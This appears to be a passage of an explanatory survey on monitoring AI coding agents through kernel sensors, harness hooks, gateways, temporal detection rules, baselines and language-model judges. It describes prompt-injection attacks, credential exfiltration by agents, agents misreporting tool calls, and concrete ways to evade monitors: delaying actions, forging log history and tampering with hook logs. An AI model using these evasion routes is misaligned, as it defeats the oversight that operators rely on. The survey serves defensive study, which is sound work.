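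Two of the three clues fail when an action comes much later. An agent can hand a job to the operating system's scheduler, which starts programs at set times. When the job runs hours later, it is a child of the scheduler and doesn't descend from the agent, and there is no recent reply to match it with. Agents have good reasons to schedule jobs, such as setting up a nightly backup, but an attacker can use the scheduler too.

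*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the delay by labelling files as well as processes. The system assigns each new prompt a number inside the kernel, which becomes the label of the process that handled the prompt. Child processes inherit the label. Files written by a labelled process also receive it, and pass it to any process that later opens them. A scheduled job therefore carries the number of the prompt that created it, whichever process starts it.

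Bao and colleagues demonstrated this on a harmful scheduled job and on a case where one agent session planted an instruction in a file and a later session obeyed it. In both, the system traced the outcome back to the original prompt. It slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. The main risk is that labels spread too far, passing from file to file until much of the machine carries the same one. Starting a new label with every independent prompt limits the spread, but Bao and colleagues did not measure how often labels reach things they shouldn't or how often the system misses a link.

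Sysdig has begun selling a product that records an agent's activity both inside the harness and in the kernel. Its technology chief, Loris Degioanni, argues that an agent can misreport a tool call but can't rewrite what it did to the system, so a mismatch between the two records counts as a detection. However, by Sysdig's own count, most processes have no entry of their own in the agent's log. A monitor would have to identify which unlisted processes are ordinary side effects of a listed command before it could treat the others as mismatches.

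### Tampering and privacy

A monitor is most exposed to tampering in the harness, because an agent with the developer's permissions can alter whatever the developer can. On Elastic's Macs, the log file's owner can change the file until the monitoring software has forwarded the new lines. Elastic therefore treats a machine as suspicious if it stays active but its hook events stop. A separate inventory tool can also find machines where the agent is present but no events arrive.

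Vendors can make hooks harder to remove. Claude Code, for example, lets administrators define hooks in centrally managed settings, and users cannot disable these hooks through their own settings. Administrators can also block most hooks from other sources, which matters because a hook is a program that runs automatically.

A kernel sensor is harder for an agent to tamper with, which is Hernández and Lo Prete's main argument for monitoring there. An ordinary user account normally cannot unload the sensor or edit its records, but an account with administrator rights often can, so the protection is weaker on the many laptops where developers have those rights.

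A monitor that records more about an agent also records more about the person using it. Elastic compares its hook logs to records of the websites people look up, which are useful in aggregate but sensitive when they concern one person. Elastic withholds the logs from most of its security staff and gives full access only to the small team that runs the system. Before the rollout, it published an internal page explaining what it would collect, why, and who could read it, and it reports that nobody objected to the principle.

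Elastic also says that the script logs commands, paths and tool names but no file contents, prompts or model responses. Each log line includes Cursor's original record alongside the extracted fields, and for a file read that record contains the whole file, so Elastic's description is accurate only if the script removes the file's contents before writing the line.

The open-source tool Agent Beacon has the opposite default and records everything unless the organisation chooses to leave out prompts, command output or code changes, according to Help Net Security. The research systems that read a harness's decrypted traffic are the most intrusive, because a developer's entire conversation with the model passes through them. An ordinary kernel sensor collects less content, but it logs the developer's other programs as well as the agent.

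### Measuring what each position checks

Vendors make broad claims about coverage, and guardscope is a method for testing them. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can turn into an effect. They defined eight placements for a control: none, three gateway arrangements, three kinds of check inside the harness, and the kernel. For each combination of path and placement, they worked out whether the control would have a chance to evaluate the action. The table gives their expected results for a plain gateway, the harness's own permission system and the kernel. "Depends" means the result varies with the organisation's setup.

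| Path | Gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness itself (tested) | No | No | Yes |
| Program that the harness starts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct network connection (tested) | No | No | Yes |
| Connection through a local helper program | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
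| Call to a local tool server through a pipe (tested) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server by another channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job left with a scheduler or background service | No | No | Depends |
| Process that outlives its tool call | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of model output without any tool call | No | No | Yes |
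| Other request to a tool server, such as fetching a document | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

Guardscope tests a placement by replaying the same 15 actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, so that every run is identical. The control under test keeps its own log, an eBPF sensor called Tracee records what happened in the kernel, and guardscope compares the two. An action counts as checked if it crossed a point where the control could evaluate it, whether the control then allowed or denied it. It counts as bypassed if it took effect without crossing any such point, and as prevented if something outside the control's policy stopped it, such as a blocked network. If the control's log shows that it denied an action, Tracee's record must confirm that the action never happened.

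The 15 actions test only four of the 15 paths, the ones marked as tested in the table. The other eleven rows are based on reasoning about how the systems work.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls to MCP servers. The other eight were file writes, program launches, direct network connections and reads of credentials. A plain gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checked only the tool calls made over HTTP. Blocking other outgoing traffic prevented two direct network actions, and routing local servers through the gateway let it check the remaining tool calls. The controls inside the harness also checked the tool calls and missed the other actions. With the harness's permission system and a gateway combined, the other eight actions still took effect unchecked.

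The team tested the kernel position with *ActPlane* (2026), a research system that enforces rules across an agent's whole process tree. It checked seven actions and missed eight. Of the seven, it allowed six and killed one program as it started. The eight it missed included all seven tool calls, because ActPlane attaches to only some of the kernel's system calls and none of those covered the tool-call channels. The "Yes" entries in the kernel column therefore describe what a sensor in that position could check, and a real product may check far less. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three Linux kernel versions the team tried.

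The harness controls and ActPlane each checked seven of the 15 actions, with no overlap, so together they would presumably have checked 14. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of combination but did not test one.

Some of the "No" entries for the harness look too pessimistic. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as an example of operations by the harness itself. But according to Anthropic's reference, a hook fires before every tool call, with one exception unrelated to files, and Elastic's Cursor hooks logged more file reads than anything else. Claude Code also has a hook that fires when a tool server asks the user for input, which is one form of the table's last path. The tests used two harnesses, Pi and OpenClaw. All the tests of controls inside the harness ran on Pi, which may differ from Claude Code in which actions reach those controls.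 The finding that a control evaluates only the actions that pass through it is sound, but those actions vary between harnesses.

Coverage also does not guarantee protection, because guardscope counts an action as checked even if the control allows a theft. The list of paths may be incomplete too, since Toyoda and colleagues compiled it in discussion with two language models and do not claim to have proved it complete.

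The positions that capture the most actions record the least context about each one. A kernel sensor can log a script's read of a key, deep in the process tree, but not which request led to it. A hook has the request and the conversation around it, but may have no record of the script. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the way agents turn a request in English directly into commands, with no layer in between. On an ordinary computer, the operating system decides which files a browser may write to, and the browser decides which cookies to send to which website, so each decision is made in a layer that has the information it requires. Suppose a company lets agents use the production key only for releasing software. An administrator can give a kernel sensor the key's path, but the sensor can't determine whether a read is part of a release. The harness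 may have the developer's request to publish version 2.1, but it would still miss a test script reading the key.

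## How do rules turn actions and sequences of actions into alerts?

Hooks and kernel sensors produce a stream of records, nearly all of them about ordinary work. A detection rule is a condition that software checks against each record as it arrives, raising an alert when the condition holds. The simplest rules check each record on its own, while others compare it with earlier records, so they can detect misuse whose individual steps look ordinary. Rules that make these comparisons need the monitor to store some history, and they can be no more reliable than that history.

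### Sysdig's four patterns

Hernández and Lo Prete wrote rules for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex that cover the same four kinds of behaviour for each agent. They chose behaviours that a kernel sensor can observe, and did not try to judge what an agent intends. The rules run on Falco, an open-source program that checks kernel events against a list of conditions.

| Pattern | What triggers the rule |
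|---|---|
| Agent installation | A package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that matches a known agent's installation |
| Outside access to an agent's configuration | A process outside the agent's own process family reads or writes files in `~/.claude/`, `~/.gemini/` or `~/.codex/` |
| Sensitive file read | A process belonging to the agent reads a file such as a stored credential |
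| Launch with safety controls disabled | Somebody starts the agent with an option that turns off its prompts or sandbox |

The launch rule matches text on the command line, and it can raise an alert before the agent has done anything. *Runtime security for AI coding agents* (Carter, 2026) gives the example of an option that allows unrestricted file writes.

The configuration rule targets other programs that steal an agent's tokens. Attackers can use these tokens to control malware as well as to run up a bill. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders found SesameOp, malware that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that an attacker who finds a token on a developer's machine can open a similar command channel without setting up an account.

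According to Hernández and Lo Prete, the rules are simple and most of the complexity is in the monitoring system that supports them. The sensor has to recognise each agent and monitor several families of system calls, since Linux offers more than one way to open a file. The rules also need exceptions for legitimate programs. Hernández and Lo Prete call the four patterns high-confidence indicators and say they tuned the rules on production workloads, but they give no error rates.

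### One rule in full

Sysdig supplies its rules to customers through a managed feed. An illustrative rule for sensitive file reads, in plain pseudocode, could look like this:

```
WHEN    a process successfully opens a file for reading

IF      the file is on the sensitive list
        (~/.ssh/id_rsa, ~/.aws/credentials, ...)
AND     the process or one of its ancestors is a known agent

UNLESS  the program is /usr/bin/ssh and the file is ~/.ssh/id_rsa
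UNLESS  the program is /usr/bin/aws and the file is ~/.aws/credentials

THEN    raise an alert giving the user, agent, program, file
        and chain of parents
```

Suppose an agent runs `npm test` and a test script opens the SSH key. The script's chain of parent processes leads back to the harness, so the ancestry condition holds. If the developer had typed `npm test` in a terminal, the chain would not include the agent, so the rule would not raise an alert even though the script would be just as malicious.

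When a process exits, Linux assigns its surviving children a new parent. A monitor that looks up ancestry only when a process opens the file may be unable to trace that process back to the agent, so it needs to record each process's parent at launch.

The exceptions specify full paths because an exception for anything named `ssh` would also cover an attacker's script with that name. Even a careful exception can suppress an alert about a real attack, because the genuine `aws` program reads the credentials file in the same way whether it is uploading a website or copying the company's data to an attacker's storage.

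The configuration rule reverses the ancestry check and raises an alert when the process does *not* belong to the agent. If the sensor no longer recognises Claude Code after an update, the sensitive-file rule silently stops working, but the configuration rule raises an alert whenever Claude Code opens its own settings, which somebody would soon notice.

The reversed check also misses theft by the agent itself. Hernández and Lo Prete cite an attack on Cursor, documented by the firm Backslash Security, in which a malicious MCP server got the agent to run a disguised shell command. The command sent out credentials from Cursor's own configuration file. A rule against outside access would not have caught this, because the agent had started the command, but a sensitive-file rule would have if its list included that file.

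### Two ordinary events in a suspicious order

An agent repairing a broken cloud login has good reason to open `~/.aws/credentials`, and agents routinely contact unfamiliar hosts to download packages or read documentation. Neither event alone is worth much of an analyst's time. But if an agent reads the credentials and two minutes later a process in its process tree contacts a host for the first time, an analyst should probably take a look.

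A rule for this sequence might use a window of five minutes. The table follows one agent session.

| Time | Event | Last credential read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Connects to a new package server | None | No alert |
| 10:04:00 | Reads `~/.aws/credentials` | 10:04:00 | No alert |
| 10:04:05 | Connects to Amazon, a known host | 10:04:00 | No alert |
| 10:06:30 | Connects to a new host | 10:04:00 | Alert |
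| 10:20:00 | Connects to another new host | 10:04:00 | No alert, because the window has passed |

A monitor's state is the information it keeps between events. Here that is the session each process belongs to, the time of each session's latest credential read, and a list of hosts already contacted. Earlier reads don't matter, because if the latest is more than five minutes old, so are all the others. The host list is a very simple baseline and has to be kept much longer.

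Written as a temporal condition, with *s* for the session and *h* for the host, the rule is:

`connect(s, h) AND new(h) AND ONCE[0,300] read_credential(s)`

`ONCE[0,300] P` is true at time *t* if *P* was true at some moment from *t* − 300 seconds to *t*, inclusive. The monitor raises an alert when the whole line is true. Because the line refers only to the present and the past, the monitor can evaluate it as soon as the process tries to connect.

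An attacker who knows the rule can get around it. A script could wait six minutes before connecting, or make a harmless connection to its server a day early so that the host is no longer new. It could also open the connection before reading the credentials and then send them over it, so the two events occur in the wrong order for the rule. A longer window would catch the script that waits, but it would also match more coincidences.

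### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested temporal rules on public collections of agent logs. Runtime verification means checking a running program or a record of its run against a formal specification. Among these collections, AgentDojo contains runs in which agents handle email, banking and travel tasks while exposed to injected instructions meant to divert them. STAC contains 483 attacks, each of which chains ordinary tool calls that lead to a harmful one. R-Judge contains 571 agent records that its makers labelled safe or unsafe.

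The team ran the test offline by replaying the logs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules, without using an agent or language model. Before the replay, a script sorted the tool calls into classes by keywords in the tools' names, so `send_money` became a financial action.

The team wrote five general policies. Each says that one class of risky action requires an earlier approval. The classes are destructive actions, switching off a protection, payments, sending data out, and changing a device or configuration. The policy for destructive actions raises an alert on:

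`destructive(a) AND NOT ONCE approved(a)`

Without a time limit, `ONCE` covers the whole record so far. In one STAC chain, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The policy raises no alert because a confirmation came before the deletion.

The AgentDojo row below covers runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Logs | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs or records flagged |
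|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | No harmless runs in the set |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The right-hand column gives false-positive rates. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, also depends on how common attacks are, and the mix of runs in a benchmark doesn't show how common they are in real use. Across 22 models in AgentDojo, the policies flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs. The detection rate on R-Judge is low because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text or bad advice, which no pattern of actions would reveal.

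The temporal part of the policies had almost no effect on these results. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so `NOT ONCE approved(a)` is always true and the policies flag every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a set of keyword rules would have produced the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, the policies flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because both the user and the attacker want the agent to make payments.

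In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alert came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. Some of these early alerts may have been unrelated to the attack, because the agent was also carrying out the user's task in those runs and the study counts any alert during the run as a detection.

### Matching values across events

The team got better discrimination from rules that track particular values. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account mentioned only in an email. A rule can separate the two by flagging a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data:

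`transfer(p) AND NOT ONCE known_payee(p)`

Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this rule reduced false positives from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but the rule also removed 75 false positives across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false positives from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

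The payee rule relies on history that an attacker may be able to write. When the team added one line to each log to present the attacker's account as a known contact, the rule stopped flagging 94% of the transfers it had caught. The email rule lost 99% of its detections. The team then changed both rules to accept a payee or contact only from the response to a lookup the agent had made. After this change, the added line no longer prevented detection, and detections and false positives on the original logs stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still evade the rules.

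### What the logs could not test

The three collections record the order of calls but have no timestamps, so nobody could use them to test the five-minute credential rule or any other rule with a time window. The team wrote its own short logs to demonstrate such rules. In one, exporting data 12 hours after the user consents is acceptable, but exporting it after 48 hours is a violation. The demonstration confirms that MonPoly handles time correctly, but it doesn't measure how well timed rules would detect real attacks.

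Approvals are almost as scarce, appearing in 6 of the 483 STAC chains and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. AgentDojo has none because the user sends only one message per run and never gets a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues checked a fourth collection, τ-bench, in which users talk with the agent throughout. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection either.

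A false-positive rate for AgentDojo's banking tasks is also a poor guide to how often a kernel rule would interrupt a programmer using a coding agent. AgentDojo's tools send emails and move money, and its logs contain no process launches or file opens from a developer's machine.

### What different rule languages can express

The rules so far come from languages of different power:

| Kind of rule | A condition it can state | What it lacks |
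|---|---|---|
| Match on one event | The agent started with its safety controls off | Earlier events |
| Temporal rule over true-or-false facts | An approval occurred in the last six steps | Particular values, such as which payee |
| Temporal rule over data | This payee never appeared in earlier account records | The meaning of free text |
| Ordinary program | The report contains something that looks like a key | A standard notation, so its author writes all the bookkeeping |

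An ordinary program can in principle check anything that other kinds of rules can. The argument for a temporal language is that a rule takes one line with an exact meaning, and an existing engine can check the agent's actions against it.

In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) combined a temporal monitor with a small program to check an example agent that responds to computer failures by running repairs and sending reports. The temporal monitor allowed a repair only if an approval had occurred within the last six steps and a backup checkpoint within the last three. It also blocked any report that the application had marked as containing a secret. The program checked each report's destination against a list and searched the report's text for the string `INTERNAL_API_KEY=`.

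Ferrando scripted 34 requests, six of them unsafe. The temporal monitor alone let through two unsafe reports, one to a destination not on the list and one with a secret the application had wrongly marked as clean. The program alone let through two repairs, one without approval and one with an approval that was too old. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones. Ferrando designed the requests himself and gave each monitor only part of the data, so the experiment shows that the two can work together but doesn't measure how well they would do against real attacks.

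The experiments also show that the records a monitor receives can change its verdict. The six-step limit counts only events that reach the monitor. If an engineer filters out routine diagnostics to save work, an approval nine steps old may appear to be only five, and the monitor will accept it. In another test, Ferrando removed the labels that linked each approval to an incident, and an approval for one incident then let through a report about a different one. Under the credential rule, losing such labels would instead cause a false alarm if one agent read a credential while another installed a package, because the monitor would combine the two events.

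Ferrando's monitor keeps its history after blocking a request and judges each later request separately. If it treated every violation as permanent, one unapproved repair request would make it refuse all later requests, including properly approved ones. Clearing its state after each refusal would erase approvals that are still valid. The monitor also counts an approval only when the application has validated it, because a model can output a false claim of permission. By that standard, the confirmation in the STAC deletion chain is weak evidence, because the log records only that the agent called a tool with that name.

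### Minor events as context

Sysdig's installation rule is informational. Installing a coding agent is normally harmless, and the rule is mainly useful for listing which of a company's machines have one. But an installation may be worth investigating immediately on a database server where nobody should be running an agent.

A monitor can also store minor events without alerting anyone and use them in a stronger rule. The credential read in the five-minute rule works this way. Another rule could combine two of Sysdig's patterns, with *m* for the machine and *a* for the agent:

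`unsafe_launch(m, a) AND ONCE[0,3600] installed(m, a)`

This rule raises an alert when an agent starts with its safety controls off within an hour of being installed. Many developers disable the permission prompts on an agent they have used for months, but when a new agent on a laptop starts that way within minutes, malware or a malicious package is more likely to be responsible. The rule would be useless on a CI/CD runner that installs a fresh agent for every job and deliberately starts it without those prompts.

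### Rules without a shared format

In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry as open source. Townsend's *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across a sequence of harmless-looking actions. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* describes it as a Python framework that analyses complete agent sessions. Cisco modelled it on Snort and YARA, two long-established tools whose users share rules for recognising malicious network traffic and files.

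Snort and YARA rules are easy to share partly because a network packet or a file is the same wherever it appears, but records of agent activity vary between agents. Cursor's hook for a shell command produces an event named `beforeShellExecution`, while Claude Code produces a general `PreToolUse` event with `Bash` as the tool. A rule written for one won't match the other, even if both agents run the same command.

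Records that look equivalent can mean different things, which is harder to handle than converting their names. For example, a rule about secrets reaching the model would be reasonable with hook records of file reads, but it would raise many false alarms with kernel records, because a program such as `grep` can open a file without passing its contents to the model.

Several groups have proposed common event formats. Agent Beacon, the open-source collector, extends the conventions of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and trust domain. The trust domain would help a rule distinguish a genuine tool response from planted text. They point out that the harness has all this information when it makes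 a tool call, so recording it would add little overhead.

These formats are designed for tool calls, but rules like Sysdig's need to know which process started another. The twelve fields don't include a process's parent, and Help Net Security reports that Agent Beacon leaves out kernel and process monitoring. The pseudocode rule for sensitive files could not run on either record, because neither would link a test script's file read to the agent that started the tests. A kernel sensor records that link, but its events have no field for an approval or a payee.

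## Can a monitor learn what is normal, or judge whether an action fits the task?

Someone has to decide in advance what a detection rule treats as suspicious. A monitor can avoid some of that work by learning what is normal from records of past activity, or by asking a language model whether each action fits the developer's request. Both approaches are meant to handle actions that are routine in one task but theft in another, such as reading a cloud credentials file.

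### Counting credential reads

Agents constantly open credential files because, as Elastic explains, projects keep their connection settings in `.env` files, which agents need for ordinary work. An alert on every read would be useless, but an alert on a change in the number of reads might be useful. In Elastic's example, a machine normally has about four such reads a day, so twenty in one hour, from paths outside the repository the agent is working in, would be worth investigating.

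An automatic version of this check needs a threshold. Suppose that on ten working days the agent on one machine read 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4 credential files. The mean is 4, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the counts typically lie from the mean, is about 1.2. A common choice of threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 7.5. The eighth read in a day would raise an alert, so a burst of twenty reads in an hour would trigger it partway through.

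However, a single day of heavy but legitimate use can distort the threshold. Credential reads tend to come in bursts, because one request to repair a deployment can require the agent to read the settings of every service. If the history included an eleventh day with twenty legitimate reads, the mean would rise to 5.5 and the standard deviation to 4.9. The threshold would then be just over 20, and the burst in Elastic's example would no longer raise an alert.

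The count also depends on what the monitor treats as a credential file. Elastic found that searching for "credentials" anywhere in a path also matched project plans with that word in their names, so it restricted the search to files named `credentials`.

### Normal for whom?

Elastic's example counts reads per machine, but a monitor could also count them per user, repository or task. A developer might have a laptop, where her agent reads about four credential files a day, and a cloud workstation, where it reads about thirty. On Monday she uses only the laptop and asks the agent to rename a database setting in a project with twenty services. The agent reads twenty `.env` files, as the task requires. On Tuesday, again on the laptop, a hidden instruction makes the agent read one key that belongs to a different project.

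| Unit | Usual record | Monday: twenty legitimate reads | Tuesday: one malicious read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | About 4 a day on the laptop | Alert | No alert |
| User | About 34 a day on both machines | No alert | No alert |
| Repository | Often 20 in a session, all inside the project | No alert | Alert |
| Task | None, because the request is new | No basis for a verdict | No basis for a verdict |

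The machine baseline is wrong on both days. The repository baseline is right on both, but only because other developers have already worked on the project with an agent. A task baseline would be the most informative if one existed, because it would show whether this kind of request normally requires those files. But a monitor that defines the task more precisely has fewer earlier examples to compare against.

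Because Elastic's logs leave out the prompt, an analyst could compare sessions but would have to guess which ones involved similar tasks.

### Sysdig's argument against baselines

Magallon (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Tooling*, a post on Sysdig's blog, that traditional behavioural baselines do not work at all for AI agents. Sysdig's own products use such baselines for containers, isolated packages that each run a particular piece of software. A web server in a container makes the same system calls, reads the same files and contacts the same hosts each day, so a departure from that pattern is meaningful.

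Like Hernández and Lo Prete, Magallon says an agent is different because users can ask it for almost anything and its ordinary work includes opening shells and contacting new hosts. Magallon adds that an agent can take a different series of actions each time it receives the same task, partly because language models choose their output with some randomness. An analyst also cannot find out what the agent might do by reading the program's code, because the decisions come from the model's weights and the text it has received.

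The randomness is the least convincing of these reasons. The mail server that Forrest and colleagues studied also behaved differently from message to message, yet its system calls fell into a small set of recurring patterns. A baseline can still work on varied behaviour if new patterns eventually stop appearing. But each new request to a coding agent can bring commands that nobody has run on that machine before. This is a serious problem for baselines of exact sequences, but less so for a crude daily count like Elastic's, which ignores the order of actions. However, such a count would miss the theft of a single key.

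Magallon recommends three measures instead. The first is detecting known bad behaviour. Magallon's example is a Falco rule for sensitive files, which raises a critical alert even when an agent's container reads a file whose name ends in `.env` or any path containing "credentials". On the machine in Elastic's example, this rule would raise about four critical alerts on an ordinary day. Magallon calls it a starting point and not a production rule, but an organisation tuning it would soon be back to needing a baseline of how many such reads are normal.

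The second measure is to restrict what the agent's container can do and treat any attempt to exceed the limits as suspicious. If the container may contact only a package server, a connection to any other host departs from the baseline, whatever the prompt was. However, someone has to set the limits, and misuse within them raises no alert. The third measure is to audit tool calls together with the prompts that led to them.

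### Agents with a fixed workflow

Magallon's objection has less force for an agent that does one job. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls and tested it on a clinic agent. The agent extracts keywords from a patient's description of their symptoms, selects medical departments and retrieves a checklist from each. The monitor needs only a gateway's log of the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order.

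TraceAegis uses past runs to arrange the tools in levels. Keyword extraction always comes first, so it goes on the top level, and the tool that analyses the keywords goes on the second. The departments share the third level because their order varies. For example, a patient with ankle pain and anxiety may be sent to orthopaedics before or after psychiatry. The system then splits each run into short chains, such as "extract, analyse, orthopaedics" and "extract, analyse, psychiatry". Finally, a language model summarises the conditions under which each chain occurred, such as knee or arm pain for the orthopaedics chain.

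A new run goes through two checks. The first looks for chains of steps that never appeared in past runs, such as choosing a department before extracting keywords. If the order is familiar, the second tests whether the conditions hold. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

Liu and colleagues generated 300 abnormal runs each for the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 289 of the abnormal clinic runs, while the same model caught 233 without the learned structure. The published precision and accuracy imply that TraceAegis raised about 10 false alarms on 300 normal runs. For the purchasing agent, it caught 280 abnormal runs and raised about 21 false alarms. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis caught 280 of the abnormal clinic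 runs but wrongly flagged about 108 of the normal ones.

In a separate exercise at a technology company, a red team (staff who test their organisation's systems by attacking them) targeted an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. A hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such disruptions. This detection rate doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt the agent's normal work.

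These results are good evidence that baselines can work for some agents, but the method depends on the tools having a natural order. A coding agent may search the project before running the tests, after running them or not at all, and none of these would be suspicious. Automated build jobs, which repeat much the same steps every time, are more promising. TraceAegis never discards a relationship it has learned, so if the supposedly normal runs it learns from include an attack, it will accept that pattern from then on.

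### Comparing the plan with the calls

Another approach is to derive the expected behaviour from the current task. The agent first lists the tools it intends to use, and the monitor compares this list with the agent's actual calls. *BekchiAI*, a monitoring platform described by Toruk (2026), sorts the tools into three sets: planned and used, used but not planned, and planned but never used.

Suppose a coding agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a shell command. If it also sends an email, the monitor counts the email tool as unplanned. But if a hidden instruction makes it upload an SSH key with a shell command, the monitor finds nothing unplanned, because the shell was in the plan. A coding agent does most of its work through a few general tools, so comparing tool names reveals little. If the plan included exact commands, harmless steps would count as deviations. For example, the agent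 can't know in advance that the tests will fail because of a missing package, so installing the package would be a deviation.

Toruk's platform also compares web addresses with a list of trusted hosts, which it builds from the plan and the accesses the operator allows, and flags any host not on the list. If an unlisted name differs from a trusted one by only one or two characters, as `examp1e.com` does from `example.com`, the platform labels it a likely impostor. Toruk's published benchmark scores measure how well agents complete tasks, not how often either comparison is wrong.

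Other systems fix the plan before the agent reads any outside material, so a hostile web page can't influence the plan. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this fails when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds while working. For example, a developer might tell the agent to "set this project up as the README describes".

### Tracing what led to each action

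AgentArmor lets the agent change course and traces the cause. It converts the log of a run into a graph whose nodes include the user's prompt, each tool, each tool's parameters and each result. The most important links are control dependencies, which connect a tool to the text that led the agent to choose it, and data dependencies, which connect a parameter to the source of its value. If a user asks the agent to send a reminder to everyone attending a meeting, the choice of the email tool depends on the user's prompt, while the recipients' addresses depend on the result of an earlier lookup.

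The log doesn't contain these links, so a language model infers them from the conversation. AgentArmor also has a registry of what each tool does internally, such as `git clone` creating a local folder.

Each node then receives two labels. Confidentiality indicates how secret the data is, or how secret the data sent to a destination may be. Integrity indicates how far the source can be trusted, or how much trust an action requires. When several sources feed one node, it takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. For every link from a source *u* to a destination *v*, AgentArmor checks that

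`confidentiality(u) ≤ confidentiality(v)` and `integrity(u) ≥ integrity(v)`

Suppose a README tells the agent to upload the developer's SSH key to an outside server. The key has high confidentiality and the server has low confidentiality, so the first condition fails. The upload requires a trusted source and the README isn't one, so the second fails too. If the developer had asked the agent to copy the key to a company server registered as suitable for secrets, both conditions would hold. The graph therefore separates the two cases even though the agent reads the same file in both.

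Wang and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo. It reduced the success rate of injection attacks from 41% to 3%, while the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 72%. CaMeL, a stricter system that also controls the flow of information, stopped every attack, but its agent completed only 48% of the tasks. In a test of nine types of attack on GPT-4o, AgentArmor detected 93% of the successful attacks and wrongly stopped about 2% of harmless runs.

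AgentArmor detected only 40% of attacks in which the injected command was part of a text that the user had told the agent to follow. Turning on a setting that forbids agents to take instructions from files in this way caught more attacks but also stopped more legitimate work.

The formal checks are also only as reliable as the links, which a language model can get wrong. Building the graph took about 70% of AgentArmor's running time of 20.89 seconds and used 13,609 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The coding session recorded at Sysdig went through five loops in ten seconds, so a check that takes this long would slow such an agent considerably.

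### A second model as judge

A simpler design gives a second language model the task and the record of the agent's actions, and asks whether the actions fit the task. This model needs no history of similar tasks because it can rely on general knowledge, such as which files an agent needs to repair a cloud login.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 22 models missed misbehaviour or raised false alarms when they acted as judges. Each of the benchmark's 1,505 pairs contains a bad and an acceptable response to the same task, such as insecure and secure code. For most models, a low rate of one error came with a high rate of the other. Openly available models missed more misbehaviour than commercial ones. A small open model that the team trained on about 154,000 examples improved mainly on the kinds of misbehaviour in its training data.

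The benchmark consists of questions, reasoning problems and code, with few logs of tool calls, so its error rates may not apply to agents. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) tests a judge on recorded agent runs. It also addresses token use, since a judge that reads the growing record before every action can use more tokens than the agent's work seems to justify.

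Their system first checks each pending action against rules that need little compute. Some rules look at one event, and others look for sequences, such as sensitive data entering the conversation before something leaves the machine. Only actions that match a rule go to the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which receives the task, the recent record and a description of the matching rules. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

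Another language model writes the rules and the judge's instructions, and revises them after studying the errors. The system keeps a revision only if it raises the score

`J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀`

where TPR is the share of unsafe runs flagged, FPR the share of safe runs flagged, *C* the number of tokens per run and *C₀* the number before tuning. After five rounds on the training runs, the figures were 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × (15.7/34.3), or 0.829, up from 0.325 at the start.

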